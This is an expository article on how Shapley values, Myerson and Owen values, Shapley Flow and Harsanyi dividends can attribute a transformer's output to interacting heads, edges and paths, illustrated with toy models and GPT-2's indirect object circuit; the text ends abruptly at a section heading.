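# Attributing Model Behavior to Interacting Paths with Cooperative Game Theory

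## Paths, ablations and effects that do not add up

Attribution, in the study of neural networks, means assigning shares of a model's output to the internal parts that produced it. A language model has hundreds or thousands of such parts, and an obvious way to learn what one of them does is to switch it off and see what changes. But the parts interact, so switching off two together often changes the output by more or less than the sum of their separate effects. Economists face the same problem when several people earn a profit together that none of them could have earned alone, and they need a rule for dividing it. Cooperative game theory studies such rules. The best known is the Shapley value, which dates from 1953. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs, have borrowed it and several related rules.

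### The residual stream

Most current language models are transformers. They split text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turn each token into a vector, and modify these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information from earlier token positions to later ones, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that processes each position separately. The model then converts the last vector into logits, one score for every possible next token. The higher a token's logit, the more probable it is.

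Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. At any depth, it equals the original token vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. The heads within a layer work in parallel, and each adds its result independently. A head's output therefore stays available to later layers unless one of them subtracts it.

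This multiplies the number of paths. If two layers have one head each, h₁ and h₂, and each layer adds its head's output to the unchanged signal, the result is (1 + h₂)(1 + h₁) = 1 + h₁ + h₂ + h₂h₁. The four terms are four paths, of which one skips both heads, two go through a single head, and one goes through both in turn. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that interpretability researchers still use because of its size, has 12 layers of 12 heads. At each layer a signal can pass through one of the 12 heads or skip them all, which gives 13¹² paths, or about 23 trillion. Only 144 of these go through exactly one head, while 9,504 go through two and 380,160 through three, and the count keeps rising for several more heads. Letting paths also go through or skip each layer's MLP multiplies the total by 4,096. Token positions multiply it again, since a head can carry information from any earlier position.

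Most of these paths may matter very little. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) cite a 2016 study by Veit and coauthors, which found that the effective paths in residual networks for image classification were mostly short. The paths also do not make separate contributions that one could measure and add. Elhage and colleagues get a clean sum only for models without MLPs, and only after freezing the attention patterns, which means fixing in advance how strongly each head draws on each earlier token. In an ordinary run, a head computes its attention pattern from the residual stream, so an early head can change which tokens a later head attends to and alter paths that the early head is not on. MLPs add further non-linearities.

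### Ablation, noising and denoising

A component is any part of the network that one can switch off or replace, such as an attention head or an MLP layer. Ablating a component means overwriting its activation, the vector of numbers it outputs on a given prompt. The simplest method, zero ablation, replaces the activation with zeros. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found that zero ablation gave noisy results. They suspected this was because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may rely on the average output of earlier ones as if it were a constant. They instead used mean ablation, which replaces the activation with the component's average over a set of reference prompts. This keeps the average output but removes whatever varies from prompt to prompt.

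A more targeted choice is to take the replacement from one specific other prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the example of "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Run the Louvre prompt and save the activations. Then run the Colosseum prompt, overwrite one component with its saved Louvre activation, and see how far the logit for "Rome" falls. This is noising: altered activations go into a normal run. Denoising goes the other way and puts normal activations into an altered run, here a Colosseum activation into the Louvre run, to see whether "Rome" comes back. In the notation of Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, where Y(a, M(a′)) is the output on prompt a with the components M set to the values they take on prompt a′, the two effects are

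noising: Y(a, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′))

denoising: Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′, M(a′))

Noising tests whether the components are necessary for the behavior, and denoising tests whether they are sufficient to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the two are not mirror images.

A toy model with three components shows why. Component C feeds both A and B, which both feed the output. The model has two paths, one through C and A and one through C and B. The score is 6 if at least one path is intact and 0 otherwise.

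Ablating A alone leaves the score at 6, because the path through B still works, and ablating B alone leaves it at 6 too. Ablating both drops the score to 0, so the separate damages are 0 and 0 but the joint damage is 6. The model needs at least one of A and B to produce its score, but someone who ablated one component at a time would conclude that C is responsible for all of it and that A and B contribute nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda describe this arrangement of A and B as an OR gate. C has an AND relation with the pair, since C has no effect without A or B, and they have none without C.

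Denoising finds all three components here, while noising finds only one. Pasting A's activation from the normal run into a run where all three components are altered returns the score to 6. This works even though C is still altered, because C was working normally when A produced the saved activation. Restoring B has the same effect, as does restoring C, because A and B then pick up its restored signal. With a pure AND gate, however, noising finds both inputs and denoising finds neither. A researcher who doesn't yet know how the components interact therefore can't tell in advance which method to trust.

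### The model as a game

Cooperative game theory considers every combination of components, not just one component at a time. The components are called players, and any subset of them is a coalition. A game, or value function, is a rule v(S) that gives the model's score when only the players in S are left intact and all the others are ablated. An intact player computes from whatever input reaches it, so in the toy model v({A}) = 0 because A receives no input from C. In denoising, by contrast, A's saved activation already includes C's contribution. In the toy model, the coalitions {A, C}, {B, C} and {A, B, C} have value 6, and the other five, including the empty one, have value 0.

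One can also define the value of a set as the score lost when its players are ablated. In this damage game, {A} and {B} are each worth 0, while {A, B} is worth 6. The relation between A and B looks different in the two games, though both use the same eight measurements.

The Shapley value turns such a table into one number per player. Imagine adding the players one by one in some order and crediting each with the change in score at the moment it joins. That change, its marginal contribution, depends on who is already there, so the Shapley value averages it over all possible orders. Lloyd Shapley introduced the idea in 1953, according to Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, and Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". For a game with n players the share of player i is

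φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all coalitions S that do not contain i, and |S| is the number of players in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

With three players there are six orders:

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0 | 6 |
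| B, A, C | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| C, A, B | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The formula gives the same result. A adds 6 when it joins the coalition {C} and nothing otherwise. That coalition has weight 1!·1!/3! = 1/6, so A's value is 6 × 1/6 = 1. The damage game also gives 1, 1 and 4, because removing players in one order is the same as adding them in the reverse order.

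These shares improve on single ablations because A and B now get some credit and the credits sum to the full score of 6. The shares sum to the full score in every game, because the axioms from which Shapley derived the rule require it. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value* lists these axioms. The players who matter divide the whole value among themselves (efficiency), so a player who never changes any score gets nothing. Relabeling the players only relabels their shares (symmetry). If two games are added together, each player's shares add as well (linearity). The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all of these axioms.

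These shares do not show the interactions that made the problem hard. A different model in which A adds 1 to the score, B adds 1 and C adds 4, regardless of which other components are active, would also have Shapley values of 1, 1 and 4. In that model, ablating A lowers the score by 1, ablating A and B lowers it by 2, and no component can substitute for another. An overseer therefore could not use the Shapley values alone to determine whether disabling A would suppress a behavior. Harsanyi dividends, which assign credit to coalitions as well as to single components, differ between the two models.

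The toy model has only eight coalitions. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small have 2¹⁴⁴, about 2 × 10⁴³, far too many to run the model on them all.

### The indirect object task

Most of the evidence on interacting heads comes from one behavior in GPT-2 small, which Wang and colleagues analyzed in 2022. Given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". They called the task indirect object identification, because "Mary" is the indirect object of "gave", and scored it by logit difference, the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. Across 100,000 prompts they generated from 15 templates, the logit difference averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3 percent of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses the task, partly because a single-token answer is easy to score and partly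 because its results can be compared with the large body of earlier work on the circuit.

A circuit is a small set of components or connections said to produce a given behavior. To find this one, Wang and colleagues worked backward from the output, looking first for heads that directly affected the logits, then for heads that affected those heads, and so on. At each step they used path patching, which replaces a head's activation only along chosen paths. They found 26 heads in seven groups. In the usual notation, 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9, counting both from zero.

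| Group | Heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the position after it |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Send the same signal by another route, using the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry the signal to the end of the prompt and steer the name movers away from "John" |
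| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Contribute little until the name movers are gone |

The algorithm is one a person might write: list the names, remove the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. The negative name movers fit this algorithm least well. Wang and colleagues speculated that these heads make the model's predictions less confident, which would limit the training loss when it makes mistakes.

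With every head outside the circuit ablated, the logit difference was within 0.46 of the full model's, so the circuit kept 87 percent of the behavior. How closely a circuit matches the full model in this test is called its faithfulness. But high faithfulness turned out to be weak evidence that a circuit is complete. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came even closer to the full model, within 0.1, although it omits heads that the model can clearly fall back on.

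### Self-repair

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by accident. Every group seemed to contain several heads doing similar work, so they ablated all three name movers at once to check for copies they had missed. They expected the model to fail at the task, but the logit difference fell by only 5 percent. Heads that had barely affected the output before now wrote the correct name into it. The negative name movers suppressed that name less, and one of them, head 10.7, switched to supporting it. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in a set-up where removing the three name movers reduced the intact model's margin of 2.57 by only 0.28.

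The eight backups are a loosely defined group. Wang and colleagues kept the heads that belonged to no other group and whose effect after the ablation exceeded 2 percent, a threshold they called arbitrary. Four behave much like name movers, and the rest attend to both names about equally or to "John".

They suspected dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network and so trains it to tolerate damage. In 2023 McGrath and colleagues ruled this out as a general explanation. They studied a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family, trained without dropout, on 1,209 factual prompts, such as which sport a given athlete plays. For each layer they compared its direct contribution to the winning token's logit with the damage from ablating it. For most layers and prompts the damage was smaller, although one would expect it to be at least as large, since ablation also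 disrupts everything downstream. In a typical case, ablating attention layer 18 caused attention layer 20 to contribute much more than it did in the intact model. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off.

Part of the compensation came instead from late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the leading token but did so less when an ablation had already reduced it. In the middle layers, where both effects were strongest, they together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. That figure is an average over whole layers, and the experiments did not test individual heads. It also means that compensation is usually partial, so single ablations are still somewhat informative. The toy model, where B compensates for A completely, is the extreme case.

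The toy model also treats A and B as interchangeable, whereas a name mover is active in the normal run and its backup mostly is not. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compare this to a standard puzzle about causation. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle without her throw, so her throw made no difference by a simple counterfactual test. Most people would still say that Suzy broke the bottle. A game records only the final score for each coalition, so its values can be the same whether A and B are both active in the intact model or B becomes active only when A is removed. The Shapley value then credits them equally in both cases. McGrath and colleagues asked whether the responsible component in a network is the one that acts in the intact model or the ones that compensate after ablation, and left the question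 open.

Those findings concerned damaged networks, but layers also counteract each other in some undamaged ones. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what adjacent layers add to the residual stream during ordinary runs. In five of the seven model families they examined, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tends to cancel part of what the previous layer wrote. The average cosine similarity between adjacent contributions was about −0.2, where 0 would mean unrelated directions and −1 exact opposites. When they intervened on a layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted the strength of its correction to match. They found no such pattern in GPT-2, so it can't explain the backup heads in the indirect object circuit. The many results on that circuit may therefore understate how strongly neighboring layers interact in newer models.

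## Choosing the players: components, edges or whole paths

The toy model's components A, B and C have Shapley values of 1, 1 and 4, but a researcher who cares about how information travels could make the two paths the players instead. Either path is enough to score all 6 points, so whichever joins first gets full credit, and averaging over the two orders gives each path 3. C gets no credit because it is no longer a player. Dividing each path's 3 points evenly between its two components would give C 3 points and A and B 1.5 each. Giving every component the full credit of each path it lies on would give C 6 points and A and B 3 each, a total of 12 when the model's score is only 6.

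The players can also be edges, which are direct connections between two components. Cutting an edge stops the receiver from getting the sender's signal. The toy model has four edges (C to A, A to output, C to B, B to output) with interchangeable roles, so each has a Shapley value of 1.5. Drawing the edge from the input to C as well doesn't change the model, but that edge gets 2.8 and the other four drop to 0.8 each.

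### Switching off one path and leaving the rest

In the toy model each path has a component to itself, so ablating A turns off one path and leaves the other on. Paths in a real network overlap more. Suppose a component D receives signals from A and B and sends its output to F and G. Four paths run through D. A researcher can't switch off only the path from B through D to G by ablating B, D or G, because each also lies on a path that should stay on. Cutting an edge fails for the same reason. To isolate that path, D would have to send F an output that reflects B's signal and send G one that doesn't, but D has only one output.

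Path patching gets around this by making copies. Wang and colleagues used it on single connections between heads in their study of indirect objects, and Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior With Path Patching*, extended it to any set of paths. Wherever several components read the same output, they give each reader its own copy of the sender and of everything upstream of it. The graph becomes a tree in which every path starts from its own copy of the input. Their example is a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to what it received:

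G(x) = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input x occurs four times, once for each path. Numbering the occurrences gives the tree:

G_T(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) = f₁(f₀(x₁) + x₂) + f₀(x₃) + x₄

The tree computes exactly what the network does when all four inputs hold the same prompt. Putting a different prompt into x₁ alone switches off the path through both layers, while f₀ still processes x₃ as usual and f₁ still receives x₂. Any subset of paths can be switched on or off this way, so the paths can be players in an ordinary game. The toy model's tree has two copies of C.

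The tree needs one input for every path, which means trillions of inputs for GPT-2 small. In practice, researchers name the few paths they think matter and feed one alternative prompt into all the others. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did this for induction heads, which continue a sequence that has already occurred in the text, in a small model with two attention layers and no MLPs. A head matches a query from the current position against keys from earlier positions, then copies values from the positions that match best. It computes all three from the residual stream. In the standard account, an induction head's queries and values depend only on the token at that position, and its keys depend on a previous-token head. On a scale where 0 percent is no better than ignoring the induction heads and 100 percent is exact, the value claim scored 64.1 percent, the query claim 48.7 and the key claim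 53.3. All three together scored 28.2, so paths outside the standard account carry much of the behavior. The separate shortfalls add up to 133.9 points, while the joint shortfall is 71.8. This difference doesn't cleanly measure interaction, because the scale uses absolute errors, which need not add even when the effects do.

### The recanting witness

In causal inference, a variable that has to be in two states at once, like D, is called a recanting witness, because it tells one story along one path and a different story along another. The term comes from *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005), which gives the example of AZT, a drug for AIDS patients that can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics. Suppose someone wants to know how AZT would affect survival if antibiotic use stayed at the level it would have had without the drug. Pneumonia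 must then harm the patient as if they had taken AZT, but lead doctors to prescribe antibiotics as if they had not. Holding painkiller use at its level without AZT creates no such conflict. AZT also causes headaches, but in this model headaches affect survival only through painkillers, so they only need to be set to their level without AZT.

In general, R is a recanting witness if an included path leads from the treatment to R, and both an included and an excluded path lead from R to the outcome. Avin and colleagues prove that experiments cannot determine the path-specific effect when such an R exists. When there is no such R, experiments can determine the effect if the model has no hidden common causes. The proof compares two models, each with three equally common types of patient. In the first model, one type has a condition only if treated, and the other two have it only if untreated.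 In the second, one type always has it, one has it only if untreated, and one never has it. In both models, two thirds of untreated patients and one third of treated patients have the condition, so trials would give the same results. But treatment changes whether a patient has the condition for every patient in the first model and for only a third of them in the second. The path-specific effect depends on which model is true, and no trial can observe the same patient both treated and untreated.

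A neural network doesn't have this problem, because a researcher can run it on both prompts and save D's output each time, so the path-specific effect can always be computed. Its meaning is less clear, since it describes a combination of states that no single run of the network produces. Causal theory doesn't settle how to interpret it. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) defines effects without such combinations, so that future randomized trials could test them, and its definitions stay closely tied to the older ones except where there is a recanting witness.

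That exception is the normal case in a transformer. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) points out that the residual stream carries every earlier output both into a head and around it. Anything upstream of the head therefore reaches the output by two routes, and patching the head changes only one of them. Noising then measures the head's own effect plus its interaction with whatever the other route carries, while denoising leaves that interaction out. The interaction disappears if later layers add the two routes' effects, as linear layers would, and Avin and colleagues likewise exempt linear models. Tree copies fix which prompt each path carries, but they do not remove the interaction, because the paths still meet in later non-linear layers. Their joint effect therefore still has to be divided between them.

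### Values for players in a graph

Roger Myerson's 1977 value applies to games in which players can cooperate only through a network of links. It splits each coalition into its connected pieces, replaces the coalition's worth with the sum of the pieces' worths, and takes the Shapley value of the resulting game. Unconnected coalitions stay in the calculation, but their pieces gain nothing from being together. In the toy model, with links from C to A and from C to B, the only unconnected coalition is {A, B}. Its worth stays 0, so the values remain 1, 1 and 4.

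Myerson's rule works badly when the pieces duplicate each other. In the denoising version of the toy model, every non-empty coalition is worth 6, and the ordinary Shapley value is 2 each. Myerson's rule adds the values of A and B because they are not linked, so {A, B} is worth 12. A and B then get 3 each and C gets 0, because C adds 6 when it joins first and subtracts 6 when it joins last and connects the other two. Adding the values makes sense for firms with separate customers, but not for two heads that raise the same logit. Skip connections also mean that the rule affects few coalitions. In GPT-2 small, any two heads in different layers have a direct link, so the only unconnected coalitions are the 48,996 groups of two or more heads within a single layer, out of 2¹⁴⁴ coalitions.

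Guillermo Owen's value, also from 1977, assumes that players come in groups. It averages marginal contributions only over orders in which the members of each group arrive consecutively. If A and B form a group, the orders A, C, B and B, C, A are excluded, and the values become 1.5 for A, 1.5 for B and 3 for C. Grouping A with C instead, as a researcher might when treating them as a single path, gives 1.5 to A, 0 to B and 4.5 to C. B gets nothing because it now joins either an empty coalition or one that already has a complete path. A researcher who chooses the groups by looking at one path first can therefore leave a substitute component with no credit.

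Grouping greatly reduces the computation. The 26 heads of the indirect object circuit have about 67 million coalitions, but only 19,200 of them occur if each of the circuit's seven groups arrives as a block. This excludes every coalition in which two or more groups are only partly present, such as one name mover with three of the eight backups. Those coalitions are the ones that would show whether a particular backup stands in for a particular name mover.

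*Shapley Flow* (Wang, Wiens and Lundberg, 2020) assigns credit to edges, which neither Myerson nor Owen does. It explains a prediction model whose inputs influence one another, as the season influences both rain and the use of a sprinkler. The method requires a known causal graph, a background input and the input to explain. At the start, every edge carries its background value. A depth-first search then follows one path at a time from source to output, updating each component on the way, and credits the change in output to every edge on that path. The search finishes everything beyond one edge before it goes back to the next. Each edge's final credit is its average over all the orders in which the search could take the edges leaving each component.

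In the toy model, the search from C goes through A first or B first, and the first route gets all 6 points. The edges from C to A and from A to the output therefore get 3 each, as do the two edges through B. If one adds the edge from the input to C, it gets 6 and the others keep their 3. Adding this edge changed the others' credit in the ordinary edge game, but Shapley Flow is designed to prevent that. Its boundary consistency axiom requires an edge to get the same credit wherever one draws the line between the model and its inputs. Another axiom requires the credits of the edges crossing any such line to add up to the full change. Shapley Flow is the only solution that satisfies these two axioms together with linearity and zero credit for edges that never matter.

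The depth-first rule excludes some coalitions of paths. If C feeds A and B, and each of these feeds both F and G, there are four paths and 24 possible orders. The search can produce only 8 of them because it finishes both paths through A or B before starting on the other node's paths. The two paths into F therefore never form a coalition by themselves, though F is where the signals from A and B meet. Owen's value excludes the same coalitions if the paths are grouped by whether they go through A or B, and Wang, Wiens and Lundberg note that their method reduces to Owen's when the graph is a tree. They demonstrated their method on random graphs and on a health survey with 18 measurements per person. In a transformer, a single search order would have to visit every path.

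The recursive Shapley value of Singal, Michailidis and Ng (2021), in *Flow-based Attribution in Graphical Models*, replaces the search with a separate small game at each node. It too assumes a known graph without cycles. It first divides the total change among the source nodes. At each later node, the players are the outgoing edges, and a coalition's value is the credit the node would have received if only those edges had passed on the change. Each edge's share is its Shapley value in this game, and the procedure then moves downstream. Edges that leave different nodes are never players in the same game. In the toy model, C receives 6 points, its two edges split them 3 and 3, and A and B pass their shares on, as in Shapley Flow. The methods can differ in deeper graphs, because an edge in Shapley Flow may still be carrying a message that its sender has since updated, while an edge in the recursive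 method is either active or inactive.

Singal and Michailidis (2024), in *Axiomatic effect propagation in structural causal models*, prove that this is the only rule that satisfies four axioms: credit into a node equals credit out, equivalent edges get equal credit, irrelevant edges get none, and credits add when one combines two populations. They also show why testing one path at a time isn't enough. Let X₂ = X₁ and Y = X₁X₂, and let X₁ change from 0 to 1. Y rises from 0 to 1, but it stays at 0 if the change passes through only the direct path or only the path through X₂. Both path-specific effects are therefore 0, while the recursive method credits each path with half of the change.

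Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, object that both methods conserve credit across cuts instead of dividing it once among all nodes. In the toy model, the components would get 6, 3 and 3 points, a total of 12. Sun, Liu and colleagues also object that only source nodes can originate credit, although blood pressure, for example, varies for reasons other than age. Their method, DAG-SHAP, fixes edges one at a time, with the edges into a node before those out of it. Until an edge is fixed, it passes on whatever its sender currently computes. In the toy model, whichever of C's two edges is fixed first restores the whole score, so C gets all 6 points and A and B get none.

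That result follows from the aim of crediting each variable only for what it does not inherit from others, which is reasonable for medical data. But in a network with fixed weights, every difference between two prompts begins at the input, so the input would get all the credit and the internal components none. The older assumption that only sources originate change, which Sun and colleagues criticize, is correct for this use.

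| Rule | Players | C | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | components | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley | four edges, summed by sender | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Shapley | two paths | none | 3 for its path | 3 for its path |
| Myerson | linked components | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Owen | components, with A and B grouped | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Owen | components, with C and A grouped | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Shapley Flow, recursive Shapley | edges, summed by sender | 6 | 3 | 3 |
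| DAG-SHAP | edges, summed by sender | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Each rule is the only one that satisfies its own list of requirements or follows from a stated restriction on orders, so the intended use can decide between them but uniqueness can't. Someone who plans to disable whole heads needs a game whose players are heads, because a path's credit doesn't measure the effect of removing a component that other paths also use.

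### Scoring paths without a full game

Two recent methods score paths in language models without averaging over coalitions. Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, which stands for Isolating Path Effects, remove a single path and leave every other path untouched. Take a path through components a, b and c, where x is the input that each normally receives and f is the function it computes. The method works out how each component's output changes and passes only that change to the next:

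Δa = −f_a(x_a)

Δb = f_b(x_b + Δa) − f_b(x_b)

Δc = f_c(x_c + Δb) − f_c(x_c)

Adding Δc to the final residual stream gives the output without the path. A variant swaps in the path's signal from another prompt, so Δa becomes the difference between a's outputs on the two prompts. In terms of the tree, the method measures what a path adds when it joins after all the others. It therefore handles overlapping paths well but misses paths that can replace each other, so both paths in the toy model would score 0.

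Brunello and colleagues search backward from the output and extend a partial path only if its score exceeds a threshold. They assume that a complete path contributes no more than the partial path it extends. This assumption can fail when two extensions with opposite effects cancel in the partial score, which makes the search drop both. On the indirect object task, the paths they found covered 97.5 percent of the known circuit's components but only 47.6 percent of its edges. On a public benchmark for circuit-finding methods, the variant with another prompt had a performance ratio (higher is better) of 2.24 for GPT-2, close to the 2.30 of a standard method that patches one edge at a time. On Qwen-2.5, a newer model with more layers, it scored 0.35 on the same task, barely above the 0.28 of a random circuit, while the best competing method reached 1.63. They suspect that the search finds too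 few paths in a deeper model.

*Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) assigns credit without ablation. It runs the model once and freezes what each component selected, meaning the attention weights of a head and the neuron activations of an MLP. Each component starts with credit equal to its direct contribution to the chosen token's logit. Working backward, the method splits a component's credit among the token positions or neurons that produced its output, then splits each share among the earlier components that supplied that position or neuron. At an attention head, it sends a third of the credit through each of the queries, keys and values. The credit ends up at the input tokens, and its total stays the same except for the effect of a safeguard against dividing by numbers near zero.

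This recovers known connections in some detail. Over 100 indirect object prompts, S-inhibition heads always appeared among the inputs to the name movers' queries, with a median rank of 1. They appeared among the inputs to the name movers' keys 48 percent of the time, with a median rank of 10. This fits the earlier finding by Wang and colleagues, who used path patching, that S-inhibition heads act through the queries. Chen and colleagues also compared the strength of a component's connections with the damage from cutting them, in models from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Within a layer, the rank correlation between strength and damage was 0.72 to 0.96.

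The credit describes one actual run, so a dormant backup head gets little or none. The method is therefore better than a game at distinguishing a component that produced the output from one that would have produced it if the first had failed. But for the same reason, an overseer can't use the credit to predict what the model will do once a head is removed. The method can also overstate a component's importance. Components in the first layer received high credit on every prompt, whether or not a name was repeated, much as a constant term would. Identifying this required comparing the prompts with matched ones in which no name occurs twice.

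### The ablation value is part of the game

Once the players are chosen, v(S) still depends on what replaces the players outside S. Suppose the score is the product of the outputs of two components, A and B. On the prompt of interest, A outputs 3 and B outputs 2, so the score is 6. The table compares three replacements.

| Outputs when ablated | Neither intact | Only A intact | Only B intact | Both intact | Shapley values |
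|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero: A 0, B 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | A 3, B 3 |
| Average: A 2, B 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 6 | A 2, B 0 |
| Another prompt: A 3, B 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | A 0, B 3 |

When ablation replaces outputs with zeros, each component is useless without the other. Only A matters when the replacements are averages, and only B matters when they come from the other prompt. The total to divide also changes, because Shapley values add up to the full score minus the score with every player ablated, which is 6, 2 and 3 respectively. In each game, the values divide the gap between the actual run and one baseline, so a component whose output is the same in both gets no credit, however much the model relies on it.

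On GPT-2, Brunello and colleagues' method scored 0.72 when it removed paths and 2.24 when it replaced them with signals from another prompt. Part of the difference comes from the benchmark, which also uses other prompts to judge circuits. But the two versions also have different aims, since only the second looks for paths that distinguish one prompt from the other. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* reports that the choice of baseline prompt can change which heads rank highest.

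The network may never produce a zero or average activation, so part of the damage from using either as a replacement can come from later layers responding to an unfamiliar input. An activation from a real prompt avoids this problem for a single component, but a coalition that mixes activations from two prompts can still put the whole network in a state that neither prompt would cause. Zero or the average may still be the right replacement for someone who plans to delete a head permanently, because the edited model will run with that value in place of the head's output.

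## Splitting a joint effect into Harsanyi dividends

Once a researcher has chosen the players and the replacement values, the game is a table of 2ⁿ scores, one per coalition. The Shapley value condenses this table to n numbers and loses the interactions. Harsanyi dividends keep one number per coalition, but each number records only what that coalition adds beyond all its smaller subsets. Writing AB for the coalition {A, B} and m for the dividend,

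m(A) = v(A) − v(∅)

m(AB) = v(AB) − v(A) − v(B) + v(∅)

m(ABC) = v(ABC) − v(AB) − v(AC) − v(BC) + v(A) + v(B) + v(C) − v(∅)

The general formula is an alternating sum over all subsets S of the coalition T, including the empty set and T itself:

m(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |S|) v(S)

In the toy model, the score is 6 if C and at least one of A and B are intact, and 0 otherwise. The single components and the pair AB therefore have dividends of 0. The pairs AC and BC have dividends of 6 each. These add up to 12, but the whole model scores only 6, so the dividend of ABC is −6. It is negative because it corrects this double count, and no component lowers the score.

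In the additive model with the same Shapley values, A always adds 1, B adds 1 and C adds 4. These amounts are the dividends of the single components, and every larger coalition has a dividend of 0. An overseer can predict the score without A by adding up the dividends of all coalitions that do not contain A. The result is 6 for the toy model, where B takes over for A, and 5 for the additive model.

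### Why the dividends add up

That prediction relies on a general fact: the dividends of all the subsets of a coalition S, including S itself, add up to v(S). *Coalition Free Energy and Adaptive Precision in Multi-Agent Cooperation* (2026) gives a short proof. Replace each dividend with its alternating sum and collect every term that contains v(R) for some fixed subset R of S. One such term comes from each coalition T that lies between R and S, and its sign depends on how many players T adds to R. If S has k more players than R, the coefficient of v(R) is

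1 − k + k(k − 1)/2 − … = (1 − 1)ᵏ

which is 0 whenever k is at least 1. Only v(S) itself remains, with a coefficient of 1.

*Top-$k$ Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (2026) notes that the dividends are also the only numbers with this property. The property determines the dividend of the empty coalition, then of each single player, then of each pair, and so on, because each new equation has only one new unknown.

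### Equal shares

The name comes from a theory of bargaining that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1959 and 1963. Besner (2022), in *The grand dividends value*, explains its central assumption: each player belongs to every possible coalition that includes it, all at the same time. Harsanyi called these coalitions syndicates. Each one guarantees its members a payment, the dividend, on top of whatever they receive from their other syndicates. If the members of every syndicate split its dividend equally, each player's total income is its Shapley value:

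φᵢ = Σ m(T) / |T|

where the sum runs over the coalitions T that contain player i. In the toy model A receives half of AC's 6 and a third of ABC's −6, which is 3 − 2 = 1. B receives the same, and C receives 3 + 3 − 2 = 4.

The formula follows from averaging over orders. When a player joins, its marginal contribution is the sum of the dividends of the coalitions it completes, meaning those whose other members are already present. *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values* (Dehez, 2015) uses this fact to show that, in any fixed order, each coalition's dividend goes to the member who joins last. In a random order, every member of a coalition T is equally likely to be last, so each receives 1/|T| of T's dividend on average.

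Other rules divide the same dividends differently. Owen's value with A and B as a group makes C the last of the three to arrive half the time, and A and B a quarter of the time each. C therefore receives −3 of the triple's −6, and A and B receive −1.5 each, which gives the values found earlier of 3 for C and 1.5 each for A and B. The Banzhaf value averages a player's marginal contributions over all coalitions with equal weight, so each member of a coalition T receives a fraction 1/2^(|T| − 1) of T's dividend. In the toy model this gives 1.5 for A, 1.5 for B and 4.5 for C. These add up to 7.5 because only three quarters of the triple's −6 is distributed among its members.

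The weighted Shapley value divides each dividend in proportion to weights that the researcher assigns. When some dividends are negative, raising a player's weight can lower its value. Raising A's weight from 1 to 4 while B and C stay at 1 lowers A's value from 1 to 0.8, because A gains another 1.8 from AC but its share of the triple's loss grows by 2. According to Dehez, Owen first noticed this in 1968.

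Harsanyi's bargaining assumptions don't suit every situation. In Besner's example, three companies pool patents, and the third company's Shapley value is 9. If it could run separate partnerships with each of the others, it would earn 5 from one and 6 from the other, 11 in total, so it has no reason to accept 9. Attention heads don't bargain or leave, so neither Harsanyi's story nor this objection to it matters much for a network, but the arithmetic still applies. *Beyond Shapley Values* (Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier, 2025) argues that the choice of game matters more than the choice of sharing rule, because Shapley's axioms concern only how the scores are divided, and no division can correct a badly chosen v.

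### The damage game has different dividends

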